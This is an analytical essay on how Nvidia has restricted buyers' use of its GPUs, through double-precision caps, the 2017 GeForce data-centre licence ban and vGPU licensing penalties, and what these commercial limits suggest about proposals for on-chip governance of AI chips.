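# Nvidia's commercial limits on GPU use as precedents for on-chip governance of AI

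## How chipmakers limit what buyers do with a chip, and why it matters for AI

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the American company that leads the GPU market, first designed its GPUs to draw images in computer games, but they now also train and run much of the world's AI. Nvidia sells the chips outright, yet it has several times imposed use restrictions, which limit what a buyer may do, or can do, with a chip already sold. Its reasons were commercial, mostly to stop one group of customers from buying the cheaper product it made for another. In recent years, policy researchers have proposed similar mechanisms to enforce rules on who may use powerful AI chips and for what. These proposals have little history of their own, so Nvidia's commercial limits are among their closest precedents.

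### One kind of chip, several kinds of buyer

Games, cryptocurrency mining and AI all involve many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. A game works out the colour of millions of pixels, most of which the chip can treat separately. A miner repeats one short calculation, called a hash, on different inputs until a result qualifies for a reward. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which can also be split into small independent pieces. Hardware with thousands of arithmetic units suits all three, so one design can serve several markets. The white paper for Nvidia's GA102 chip, for example, lists the same design in two cards from GeForce, Nvidia's consumer line sold mainly for games, as well as in a workstation card and the A40, a GPU for data centres.

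Nvidia's GeForce and data-centre GPUs differ far more in price than in silicon. Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres*, a news report on Nvidia's 2017 licence ban, listed a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at £800 and a Tesla V100, the data-centre GPU of the day, at £10,000, more than twelve times as much.

Lambda's *Deep Learning GPU Benchmarks* measured training speeds on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, of about 369 images a second for the V100 and 204 for the GTX 1080 Ti. At that rate, the twelve GeForce cards would process about 2,450 images a second, more than six times as many as the V100. That is an upper bound, since it assumes that the work splits perfectly and leaves out the machines, power and floor space that twelve cards need. Lambda sells computers built around GeForce cards, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the University of Toronto's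 *Hardware Sensitivity*, a benchmark page with no such interest, also shows performance gaps far smaller than the gap in price: the 1080 Ti and similar older cards are only around 30% behind the faster group on image classification, and roughly 50% behind on the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

Besides speed, the V100 offered 16 gigabytes of memory with error correction, against 11 gigabytes on the GeForce card, and special units for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, according to Nvidia's data sheet. Those extras explain some of the price difference, but probably not most of it. AnandTech's specifications for the Titan V, a $3,000 workstation-class card, show the same number of general cores and matrix units as the V100, which Lambda priced at about $9,800.

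### Why a seller gains from a worse product

Economists call this practice market segmentation, which means selling similar hardware to different groups at different prices and keeping the groups apart. Keeping them apart is the hard part, because buyers charged the higher price will use the cheaper product if they can.

A seller can keep the groups apart by deliberately making the cheaper product worse. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named this practice in *Damaged Goods*, and the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) retells their best-known example. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that was identical to the more expensive one, except for added chips that cut its speed in half.

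As a hypothetical example, suppose a game player would pay £800 for a card and a data-centre operator would pay £10,000 for the same card. If the seller offers only that card at one price, it must either lose the player or charge the operator far less than the operator would pay. Now suppose the seller adds a restricted version that is still worth £800 to the player, because the restriction does not affect games, but only £1,000 to the operator. If the restricted card is priced at £800, the operator would gain £200 by buying it, so the seller can charge up to £9,800 for the full card before the operator switches.

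The price the seller can charge for the full card depends on the restricted card being worth only £1,000 to the operator. If the operator's work changes so that the restricted card is worth £6,000 to them, buying it at £800 leaves them £5,200 better off, and the most the seller can charge for the full card falls to £4,800. If someone finds a bypass (any method that restores the restricted function without the seller's permission) and the restricted card becomes as good as the full one, that maximum falls to £800.

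*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) works out when a seller should offer a damaged version alongside the full product. Suppose a customer would pay *v* for the full product and λ(*v*) for the damaged one, and each costs *c* to make. Selling both raises profit if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, near the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. Roughly, the damage has to remove a larger share of the value for customers who would pay more. If it removes the same share for everyone, the seller does better to offer only the full version. The ideal restriction leaves low-value buyers' use intact and makes the damaged product worth no more to high-value buyers than to low-value ones.

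Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a damaged version of a product can leave the seller and every type of customer better off, since without it some people might face only the high price and buy nothing. But it also gives the seller a lasting reason to restrict the product, and some customers a lasting reason to get round the restriction. McAfee gives the example of a Sharp DVD player whose remote control had a plastic cover over the button for playing European discs, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it.

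### Four layers at which a limit can sit

A GPU maker has better options than a plastic cover, because it can place a limit at any of four layers. The layers differ in who can change the limit after the sale and in what someone must defeat to bypass it.

The outermost layer is licence text. Users accept Nvidia's terms when they install its software, and Nvidia can rewrite those terms for each new release. No technical barrier enforces them, so a buyer who ignores them risks only discovery and a legal claim. The 2017 ban covered Nvidia's software but not the cards themselves, so, as Computing pointed out, owners could carry on by staying on older software, though they would lose later updates and support.

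The next layer below the licence is the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the GPU. Nvidia can change a limit in the driver by publishing an update. But the driver runs on a machine the owner controls, so the owner can refuse the update, go back to an earlier version or alter the code. To bypass the limit, the owner has to defeat the driver's own checks. If no deeper layer backs up those checks, the chip will then carry out the commands it receives.

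Signed firmware is harder to tamper with. Small processors inside the GPU run this code only if it carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same principle in the secure boot of personal computers, which checks the firmware's signature before the system starts up. Only the holder of the signing key can issue a new version, so the GPU's owner can decline an update but cannot write one. To bypass a limit in the firmware, an attacker needs the key, a flaw in the code or circuitry that checks signatures, or a signed version that lacks the limit.

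The deepest limits are in the chip itself. A fuse is a one-time-programmable element that records a chip's permitted configuration at the factory, and after that neither the owner nor Nvidia can reset it. Some circuit or piece of firmware has to read the fuse and enforce its setting, and an attacker may find it easier to trick that circuit or firmware than to alter the fuse. Nvidia can also leave a unit out of the chip entirely, in which case no code can turn it on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes going further by scattering many small security blocks through a chip's working logic. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them.

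Each step down makes the limit harder to bypass, but it also leaves the seller less free to change the limit later. The University of Groningen's page describes how Tesla sold a version of one model with a 75 kWh battery that software limited to 60 kWh, then made the full capacity available to drivers fleeing a hurricane in Florida. Tesla could not have done that with a physically smaller battery. Rules for AI chips would face the same trade-off, because a rule that fits this year's AI models may not fit next year's.

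### The double-precision cap

Nvidia has imposed its oldest familiar restriction, slow double precision, at several of these layers. Computers store fractional numbers in formats of different lengths. Double precision, or FP64, uses 64 bits for each number, and single precision, or FP32, uses 32. Gupta explains in an Nvidia article, *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*, that scientific and engineering simulations rely on FP64. Games hardly need it. Slowing it therefore comes close to McAfee's ideal restriction, because it makes the card nearly useless to a laboratory without affecting game players.

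Smith (2013), in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX Titan, Part 1*, described two ways Nvidia had kept GeForce cards slow at double-precision arithmetic. The company artificially capped the GTX 580's performance and built the GTX 680 with very few double-precision units.

The Titan, a $1,000 card from 2013, was an exception. Its large GK110 chip had full double-precision (FP64) hardware, but by default it ran FP64 work at 1/24 of the single-precision rate. Owners could raise this to 1/3 by changing a setting in the driver's control panel. Smith attributed the slow default to heat and clock speed, not to pricing. Nvidia protected its more expensive cards instead by leaving error-correcting memory and some features for linking many GPUs out of the Titan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* put the price of the equivalent data-centre card, the Tesla K20X, at close to $8,000.

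Nvidia then released the GTX 780, a close relative of the Titan, for $650. Unlike the Titan's driver, its driver had no setting for full-speed double precision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 780 Review* ran a financial simulation in double precision and concluded that Nvidia had deliberately slowed the card to protect the Titan. A benchmark can't show whether the driver alone enforced the limit or whether something at a lower level also did.

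In later gaming chips, Nvidia built the limit on double-precision (FP64) arithmetic into the circuits. PC Perspective's *Is Enterprise Ascending Outside of Consumer Viability?* (2016) reported that Nvidia had split its largest design into two chips, one for computing and a smaller one for games. The gaming chip ran FP64 at 1/32 of the single-precision rate, compared with 1/2 for the computing chip. In the GA102 the ratio is 1/64. According to Nvidia's white paper, the GA102 has two FP64 units for every 128 FP32 cores, included so that programs containing double-precision code still run correctly.

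Not all of this was deliberate damage. PC Perspective attributes the split largely to cost. The gaming chip measured 471 square millimetres, where earlier top-end chips had measured about 600, and more of the smaller chips fit on each silicon wafer. The GTX 780 is good evidence that Nvidia will hold back something it has already built. The later chips are weaker evidence of that, because leaving the units out saved money anyway, but they are much stronger barriers.

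The FP64 cap stopped working without anyone breaking it, because neural networks train well in single precision or less. A card that is bad at FP64 can therefore still be good at AI. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) reported that customers had begun to fill data centres with GeForce cards, and argued that Nvidia could no longer limit the cards' performance for business users without also limiting it for consumers. In the invented example above, this is when the restricted card's value to the operator jumps from £1,000 to £6,000. Nvidia responded by changing the licence, the outermost layer of restriction.

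### On-chip governance

On-chip governance uses mechanisms built into an AI chip or its firmware to verify or enforce rules on how the chip is used. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the concept in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their first concern was export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get round the restrictions, and the seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country. A follow-up CNAS report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), stated that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised owner from using an exported AI chip.

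The January report describes two main tools, verification and operating licences. Verification lets another party check a user's claim about what a chip is doing, such as how much computation a training run has used, without seeing the user's private data. An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that must be renewed at intervals, or the chip slows or stops. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue each licence, and a security module on the chip would enforce renewal.

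CNAS claims that much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance is already in wide use, including on leading AI chips. Its examples are the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications; Google's data centres, where the company remotely checks that nobody has compromised its chips; and the security modules that some video games require to prevent cheating. It adds that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy a licence to unlock functions of a chip they already have.

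These examples show that the components exist, but they are weaker evidence that the components would withstand an attack. Google checks its own chips, and an Intel customer who wants an extra function can pay for it, so neither has much reason to defeat the mechanism. The CNAS report warns that makers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government that has smuggled in several thousand chips would be such an attacker. The report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to achieve adequate security.

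Nvidia's restrictions are closer to the hard case for on-chip governance, because buyers had physical possession of the cards and many of them could make money by bypassing the limits.

### Willingness and ability

Two questions about each restriction need separate answers. Was Nvidia willing to restrict use, and could it make the restriction hold?

Nvidia showed its willingness to limit its chips by giving up engineering time, customers' goodwill and sales to people who wanted the full product, and by what it did after a bypass appeared. This evidence is hard to apply to AI governance because market segmentation is profitable. In the invented example, the restriction let the seller charge £9,800 for a card that would otherwise have had to compete with one at £800. A limit that a government wants may bring in no revenue, or may lose the company a whole market, so a firm that readily restricts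 chips to segment its market might still fight the government's limit.

A chipmaker's ability to limit how buyers use a chip depends on the layer where the limit is applied, how long the limit lasted and who was trying to remove it. A commercial limit can succeed even if some buyers bypass it, provided most of the high-paying customers keep paying, whereas a limit on dangerous uses of AI might fail because of one determined buyer with enough chips. So a quick bypass of a limit that Nvidia had barely protected is little evidence of what its engineers could build if they had to, and a limit that nobody broke may have lasted only because few people had a reason to try.

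## The 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centres

Late in 2017, Nvidia added a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment" to the driver licence for its GeForce cards and the more expensive Titan cards. The clause prohibited using the software in data centres except for "blockchain processing", which means cryptocurrency mining, as De explained in *Nvidia Curbs Data Center GPU Use*. The licence therefore allowed a company to use GeForce cards in a data centre to mine Ethereum but not to train a neural network.

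### When the clause took effect

Sources differ by about a month on when Nvidia changed the licence. Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, told its customers on 21 December 2017 that Nvidia had revised it on 30 November. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) printed a machine translation of that notice. But *Nvidia*, a report from the first days of January 2018 by the British technology news site The Register, described the change as only a few days old. Its reporter had found a copy of the licence page in Google's cache, dated 31 December, without the data-centre clause.

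The later date can't be right, because Sakura had described the new term ten days before the date of the cached copy. On 25 December, a user of the Linux-based system Ubuntu filed a bug report, *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver* (2017), after seeing the clause on Nvidia's download page.

The likely explanation is that Nvidia had two driver licences on its website. In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a thread on the forum of the translation software OpenNMT, one user found nothing about data centres on Nvidia's licence page, then found the clause by adding a GeForce tag to the page's address. The addresses in Sakura's notice include a similar tag. Without the tag, visitors probably got Nvidia's general driver licence, which has no data-centre clause and was still online in August 2026. The Register's cached copy was most likely this general licence.

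The best date is therefore 30 November, although Sakura is the only source for it. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the computer seller Lambda, gives the same date but takes it from Sakura.

### How a driver licence reaches a card

Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the driver. The 2017 GeForce licence covers the software and, in its opening lines, expressly excludes the sale of the hardware. The driver is copyrighted, and installing it makes a copy, which the licence permits. If the customer breaks any term, that permission ends automatically and the customer must destroy the software. On Nvidia's argument, a customer who keeps running the driver in a data centre therefore infringes copyright as well as breaking a contract.

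The argument is convincing only if buyers need the driver. The Register noted that the cards can't reach their full potential without Nvidia's software. A commenter on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* pointed out that the restriction would not apply to anyone using Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, but thought that switching to the rival chipmaker AMD was probably the better option in practice. Switching was hard for AI companies. DatacenterDynamics reported that AI developers had widely adopted CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and that AMD's software had been less successful.

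Nvidia told CNBC, in a statement that Slashdot quoted, that it would hold owners to the new terms only if they downloaded new drivers. Lambda's post instead used the drivers' release date, so the clause would not apply to any driver released before 30 November.

The Ubuntu user's experience did not fit either account neatly, because the same driver came with different terms depending on where the user got it. When the user tried to download an older driver, version 384.90, Nvidia's site displayed the new licence for that version too. The user already had version 384.90 from Ubuntu's own package, and the licence file in that package did not contain the clause.

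Staying on an old driver avoided the ban only temporarily, because new cards need new drivers. Slashdot readers also worried about missing security fixes. One, Xesdeeni, asked whether Nvidia could lawfully attach new conditions to hardware people already bought if they needed the updates to fix bugs. No court seems to have ruled on this.

### What counts as a data centre

Nvidia did not define "datacenter" in the licence. When The Register asked for a definition, a spokesperson conceded that "there are many different types of data centers" and described them as typically larger deployments, often in racks of several servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. Lambda guessed in its post that the ban would cover a warehouse full of servers but not a small rack in an office server room. A Slashdot commenter raised a harder case, asking whether fifty desktop computers stacked in a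 special room would count and, if so, how they differed from a school computer lab.

A senior technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that the clause exposed researchers to legal threats, and that much of the facility's data did not need the double precision of Tesla cards, Nvidia's data-centre line. Nvidia replied that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial uses, or other research that did not operate "at data center scale".

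That assurance is not in the licence. Under its own terms, the 2017 licence is the complete agreement between the parties, and only a document signed by an authorised Nvidia officer can change it. A spokesperson's remark to a journalist could not change it, so a university with a large GeForce cluster was relying on Nvidia not to enforce the ban.

The vagueness probably helped Nvidia in negotiations, because a cautious buyer would ask the company before building anything. Nvidia told users in doubt to contact its enterprise sales department. In court, the vagueness would have weakened its case, because Nvidia would have had to prove that a particular room was a data centre.

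Nvidia would also have had to show that the clause was valid where the customer was. Nvidia chose Delaware law for the licence, but if local law does not permit a term in full, the term applies only as far as that law allows. Because contract and copyright law differ between countries, the same clause might bind a company in one country and not in another. Many software licences have a similar provision for local law, so its inclusion doesn't suggest that Nvidia doubted this clause in particular. Commenters under TechPowerUp's report disagreed even about American law. One insisted that a manufacturer can't dictate how buyers use hardware that depends on its driver, while others saw no difference from any other commercial software licence.

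### The notice to Sakura Internet

The best-documented case of enforcement is Nvidia's letter to Sakura. TechPowerUp described Sakura as one of the largest data centres in Japan and the first to receive such a notice. Sakura rented out dedicated servers, each used by a single customer. Two of its four-GPU models contained Titan X cards, one model using Nvidia's Maxwell generation and the other the later Pascal generation.

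Nvidia wrote that, under the new terms, installing the GeForce driver on these servers infringed its reproduction right under copyright. It asked Sakura to stop offering the four-GPU model where customers had downloaded the driver on or after 7 December 2017, but the machine translation is garbled here, so the exact demand is uncertain.

Sakura told customers that it was still examining the letter with experts, but that it would temporarily stop taking new orders for both Titan X models because of the possible inconvenience to them. It kept offering its servers with the Tesla V100, P100 and P40. Three weeks after the licence change, and without Nvidia going to court, new customers who wanted a GPU server in this range had to rent one with Nvidia's more expensive cards.

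Nvidia wrote to the hosting company, Sakura, although the complaint concerned drivers that Sakura's customers had downloaded. Sakura was a much easier target than its customers because it advertised its hardware, it depended on Nvidia for Tesla cards, and one letter to it affected many users. A business that keeps GeForce cards in its own building without advertising them is much harder to find.

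The suspension may have become permanent. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025), a specification sheet for the same server series, lists only the V100. But the Titan X was many years old by 2025, and Sakura would probably have dropped it anyway.

Nvidia told The Register that when it was told of an unlicensed use, it would generally ask the user for their reasons and try to meet the need case by case. An anonymous Slashdot commenter claimed that the company had already been tougher on firms that install ready-made clusters, and had kept them from selling clusters with GeForce cards for a couple of years. Nobody else has confirmed this. If it is true, Nvidia's control over whom it supplied may have mattered more than the licence.

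### Nvidia's reason and its critics' reason

Nvidia justified the ban on technical grounds. It told CNBC and The Register that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat, stacked racks and round-the-clock operation of data centres, and that it wanted to discourage "potential misuse". Tesla cards, by contrast, came with business support, a guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty that covered data-centre work.

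The concern about reliability had some basis. A Slashdot commenter complained of the time lost to debugging machines full of gaming cards that ran day and night, some of which hung after eight hours of constant use. But a seller worried about failing cards can refuse to honour the warranty. The technician at the medical research facility told The Register that most places would happily accept that a consumer card might lose its warranty if used in a server. Nvidia went further and withdrew permission to use the driver in data centres.

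Critics thought Nvidia was protecting its Tesla sales. A Tesla V100 then cost more than ten times as much as a top GeForce card, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* attributed the ban to the high profit margins on Tesla cards. The timing supports the critics' view. Limits on double precision no longer kept AI companies from using GeForce cards, and DatacenterDynamics reported that Nvidia's share price had risen by about 85 percent in 2017 as AI researchers turned to its chips.

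The blockchain exception is the best test of the two explanations, and it supports the critics' explanation. Large mining operations also run their cards day and night in hot, crowded rooms, so a rule meant to protect the cards from those conditions would have covered miners too. Nvidia could fairly have argued that a miner loses only a little income when a card fails, whereas a business customer needs reliable service. But it did not make that distinction in its press statements, and the licence does not make it either, since the ban also covered AI startups that were happy to replace broken cards.

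If the aim was to protect Tesla sales, the exception for mining is easy to explain. HotHardware noted that even the higher-end GeForce and Titan cards were often not cost-effective for mining, so miners were very unlikely to pay Tesla prices. If Nvidia had banned mining in data centres, it would have lost GeForce sales and gained almost no Tesla sales. Sales to miners mattered in 2017. De links their demand to a quarter in which Nvidia's revenue rose 56 percent from a year earlier, to $2.23 billion.

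Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggested that Nvidia saw mining as a probable bubble and was happy to take the short-term sales, but wanted to move AI customers to its expensive chips in the longer term. A Reddit user whom HotHardware quoted said that Nvidia allowed mining because that market was still competitive, but made machine learning customers pay more because it had a monopoly there.

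Nvidia's leniency towards small research groups fits the same pattern, since many of them could not have afforded Tesla cards either. It also fits Nvidia's account, because a few cards in a laboratory don't run under the conditions of a large data centre. The exception for miners is much harder to reconcile with that account.

### The clause in 2026

The ban is still in Nvidia's driver licence, and the wording is now stricter. The version of 25 February 2025, which was on Nvidia's website in June 2026, permits the use of GeForce and Titan software only on GeForce or Titan cards "you own", and does not license it for "datacenter deployment". The licence no longer makes an exception for blockchain, and it still does not define a data centre.

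Nvidia had dropped the exception by 27 February 2023, the date on the licence that Debian, a Linux distribution, includes with a later Nvidia driver. By then Nvidia no longer welcomed miners as GeForce customers, and had been limiting the mining speed of some of its gaming cards since 2021. But the older GeForce licence, which includes the exception, was still on Nvidia's Singapore website in July 2026.

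A company that rents out GeForce servers can now break the licence in three ways: it provides commercial hosting with the software, its customers run the driver on cards they do not own, and its servers are usually in a data centre. The 2017 licence also barred commercial hosting, so a rental business could have broken it even without the data-centre clause.

The current licence also gives Nvidia two powers that the 2017 text did not. Customers must provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests to verify their compliance. Nvidia also keeps the right to enforce a term after a delay, so a rental company that has operated undisturbed for years has no guarantee that it can continue.

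Many companies seem willing to take that risk. The Ubuntu user who reported the licence problem in 2017 was renting a server with a GeForce GTX 1080 from the hosting company Hetzner, and wrote that many data centres offered no other kind of GPU. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a later thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud startup pointed out that LeaderGPU was renting out GeForce RTX cards while describing itself as a member of Inception, Nvidia's programme for startups. The founder asked whether Nvidia tolerated this from startups but not from big cloud providers. A reply in Nvidia's voice said that the company did not allow GeForce in data centres except for blockchain, and that customers who used it there were violating the licence. The reply did not explain LeaderGPU's membership.

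The practice continued openly in 2026. Cloudzy's *GPU VPS ホスティング*, a Japanese-language sales page online in April of that year, offers virtual servers with GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards alongside the A100, a data-centre GPU. The servers come with CUDA and PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, already installed. Cloudzy would be unlikely to advertise these cards by name if it feared a letter like Sakura's.

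These examples show that the ban is far from fully effective, but not how many GeForce cards are in data centres. Rental companies are visible because they have to advertise, but there is little good evidence about private AI clusters, since a company that trains models on its own GeForce cards has no reason to publicise the breach. Small rental firms are also a poor guide to the behaviour of the largest buyers, who have legal departments and need Nvidia's goodwill to obtain its best chips. The ban may still achieve most of what Nvidia wanted if it keeps those buyers on data-centre GPUs.

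Neither Nvidia nor any customer is known to have sued the other over the clause, but disputes may have stayed private. Both the 2017 and the 2025 licences require the parties to try to settle a dispute informally and then take most claims to arbitration, which is usually private. Nvidia can still ask a court for an order to protect its copyright, but the Sakura case suggests that a letter may be enough.

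Nvidia does not appear to have backed the clause with a technical block either. A Slashdot reader discussing the ban described the closest thing to one, which was that Nvidia's driver stopped with an error when it detected that the card was in a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that cloud companies rent out. This hindered one common way of sharing a server, but it did not detect data centres, so it would not have affected a company that rented out whole machines, as Sakura did. Cloudzy now advertises direct access to GeForce cards from virtual servers.

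The current licence lets Nvidia collect configuration data, such as the type of GPU and operating system, when someone installs the driver on Windows. The listed purposes are setting up the system, delivering services and improving products, and do not include checking where the card is. The provision does not cover Linux, the usual operating system on AI servers. Some researchers have proposed enforcing such terms through the chip itself, but in the GeForce case Nvidia has relied on the licence and on its customers' caution.

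## Licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia's software checks for a licence on virtual GPUs (vGPUs), whereas nothing on a GeForce card checks whether it is in a data centre. A vGPU is a share of a physical GPU that Nvidia's software assigns to a virtual machine. In most set-ups, it runs at full speed only while the virtual machine holds a current licence, and the machine slows down if the licence expires and it can't get another. This licensing system is the closest thing Nvidia sells to the operating licences that CNAS proposes for AI chips.

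### One card, many desktops

Many companies run their employees' desktops on servers in a data centre. Each employee sees the desktop on a laptop or tablet, but the programs run in a virtual machine, and one server runs many such machines. A whole data-centre GPU is far more than one employee needs, so the company uses vGPU software to divide a card's memory into shares. The virtual machines usually take turns on the card's processors. An Nvidia driver inside each virtual machine operates that machine's share much as it would operate a whole card.

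Nvidia's A16 card has four GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. The smallest share of memory a virtual GPU can have on cards of that generation is 1 GB, so one A16 could serve up to 64 desktops.

The buyers include large employers that need vGPUs for ordinary office work. In ChannelBuzz.ca's *New NVIDIA vGPU release targets work from home audience* (2020), Anne Hecht, who markets the software at Nvidia, described one of the company's biggest deals, with a retailer that was setting up at least 6,000 virtual desktops for office staff working from home. Designers and engineers use vGPUs for 3D models. Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ* lists eight cloud companies that offer vGPUs, some of which supply the licence while others expect customers to bring their own.

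Nvidia's packaging and pricing guide divides these customers into three tiers, at the following suggested prices:

| Tier | Typical user | Price per user per year | Displays | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Applications (vApps) | Staff who open programs on a shared server | $10 | One, up to 1280 × 1024 | No |
| Virtual PC (vPC) | Office workers with a full desktop | $50 | Up to four, at up to 5K | No |
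| RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS) | Designers, engineers, AI developers | $250 | Up to four, at up to 8K | Yes |

Nvidia's virtual GPU licences segment the market with almost no use of hardware. Nvidia recommends the A16 for both office desktops and entry-level workstations. A company that fills the card with 64 desktops owes $3,200 a year for the office tier or $16,000 for the workstation tier. The office tier lacks CUDA, Nvidia's interface for general computing, which few office workers would miss and many engineers need. Leaving it out therefore comes close to McAfee's ideal restriction. Nvidia also varies the price by type of customer, charging schools and universities $50 for the workstation licence.

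A company pays for the number of people using the software at one time. In an example from the FAQ, a firm with 1,000 users needs 600 licences if no more than 600 of them are ever connected at once.

AI work on shared GPUs comes under a different product, AI Enterprise, a bundle of Nvidia's AI software that costs much more. Nvidia's *Pricing* lists it at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $1,125 for universities and qualifying startups. In the public cloud it costs $1 per GPU per hour, or $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year. But Nvidia includes a five-year subscription with each H200 NVL and with some versions of the H100, so many owners of those cards don't pay for it separately.

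### From boot to shutdown

A customer who buys vGPU licences gets them in an account on Nvidia's licensing portal and assigns them to a licence server. An administrator then creates a small file, called a client configuration token, and copies it to each virtual machine. The token contains the server's address and a digital signature that lets the virtual machine detect changes to the file.

When a virtual machine boots, its Nvidia driver loads and the machine requests a licence from a server over the network. If a licence is free, the server lends it to the machine, which normally returns it at shutdown. According to Nvidia's manual for release 20 of the software, administrators can instead have the machine borrow a licence when a user logs in and return it when the user logs out, so a desktop left on overnight with nobody logged in doesn't hold a licence.

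Each loan also has a time limit, after which a machine that is still on must obtain a new licence from the server. According to Nvidia's manual for release 8, the default limit was one day, and administrators could choose anything from ten minutes to seven days.

If someone cuts the power to a virtual machine, it can't return its licence, and the server keeps that licence reserved for seven days, according to Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off*. Suppose a software company owns 100 licences and its automated tests create and forcibly power off 20 new virtual machines a day. After five days it has no licences left, although it is hardly using any. Nvidia names automated testing as a setting where this can happen.

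Customers can use a cloud licence server that Nvidia hosts on its portal or run one on their own premises. The local server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads licences from the portal and uploads them by hand. Since release 15, a virtual machine without a network connection can also use a licence file stored on the machine itself.

A local licence server suits organisations that don't let their servers contact outside companies, but it gives Nvidia less control than the cloud version. Nvidia runs the cloud server, which grants or refuses each request. With a local server, Nvidia decides how many licences to issue, and the customer then runs the server that hands them out. Proposals for offline licensing of AI chips face the same loss of control, and the customers involved are less trustworthy.

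Nvidia still has some influence over local servers through updates. Customers who want release 18 or later of the vGPU software must first upgrade their local server to version 3.4 or later, or licensing may fail. But Nvidia has not used this influence to cut off customers with old equipment. When it ended support for its previous licence server in July 2023, servers already installed kept working, although customers could no longer manage them through Nvidia's old licensing site.

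### A machine that loses its server

A virtual machine that boots without a licence starts at full capability. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16, after 20 minutes the software limits the display to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA. After 24 hours, the limit falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The software also restricts how much of the GPU's resources programs can claim, which prevents some from starting or drawing correctly.

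For comparison, cinema films usually run at 24 frames per second. At 15 frames per second, movement on the screen looks jerky, but an employee can still write emails and edit spreadsheets. At 3, even moving a mouse pointer accurately is difficult.

A machine that already has a licence when its server fails keeps full capability for much longer. The default is seven days if it uses the cloud server, according to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a page about vGPUs for AI and other computing. Customers with a local server can set a different period. However, a sample status report on the same page shows a licence that expires the next day.

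If an engineer's virtual workstation borrows a licence when it boots at 9:00 on Monday and the licence server breaks down at noon, the workstation keeps working as before because its licence is still valid. If the IT department repairs the server that afternoon, the engineer never notices.

Suppose the server stays down. The engineer shuts the workstation down on Monday evening and boots it again at 9:00 on Tuesday. It can't get a licence for the new session, so the countdown to the penalties starts at 9:00. The engineer works normally until 9:20, then has a jerky display and slow CUDA programs for the rest of the day. If the workstation stays on overnight, CUDA stops at 9:00 on Wednesday and the display drops to 3 frames per second. When the IT department repairs the server at 10:00, the workstation gets a licence and returns to full speed without a reboot.

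The reboot therefore caused more disruption than the broken server. A colleague who left an identical workstation running on Monday evening might have kept full speed all week if the administrator had chosen the longest licence period.

If a machine that uses vGPUs for AI boots without a licence, it runs normally for 20 minutes and then drops directly to what Nvidia calls an idle level of computing performance. That would stop any serious AI training, but it would not affect a job that finishes within 20 minutes of booting.

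The two-step schedule is still current, or nearly so. The manual for release 20 keeps the steps at 20 minutes and 24 hours but no longer gives the frame rates. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026), a support page for the same release, explains that CUDA is disabled on unlicensed machines, which makes the graphics benchmark Luxmark crash. Nvidia does not count this as a bug. By November 2026 the documentation had moved on to release 21, and Nvidia's *Known Issues* still listed the crash.

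Nvidia's packaging guide appears to contradict all this. It says that vGPU software runs "with or without a valid license server connection", so that a lost connection or a shortage of licences doesn't spoil the user's experience. Taken literally, that is true only for a while. But the guide describes the licence server mainly as a tool for customers to count their own use, and Nvidia lets them use any other reliable method. Nvidia seems to expect that most shortfalls will be honest mistakes.

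### From immediate to gradual penalties

Nvidia used to penalise unlicensed vGPUs more harshly. According to its *GRID Licensing* (2016), a manual for what Nvidia then called GRID software, an unlicensed vGPU was restricted as soon as it booted. The display ran at 3 frames per second and at no more than 1280 × 1024, and some programs would not run correctly. The software kept requesting a licence and lifted the restrictions when it got one.

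Nvidia's earlier GRID K1 and K2 cards could run vGPUs without a licence. The licence requirement applied to the newer Tesla M6 and M60, and the first edition of the licensing manual, for GRID 2.0, dates from September 2015. Nvidia thus began to charge for vGPU software when it introduced a new generation of hardware, and did not extend the requirement to cards it had already sold.

Under the 2016 rules, a machine that had obtained a licence could run for seven days without contacting the licence server. By release 8, Nvidia had cut the default to one day.

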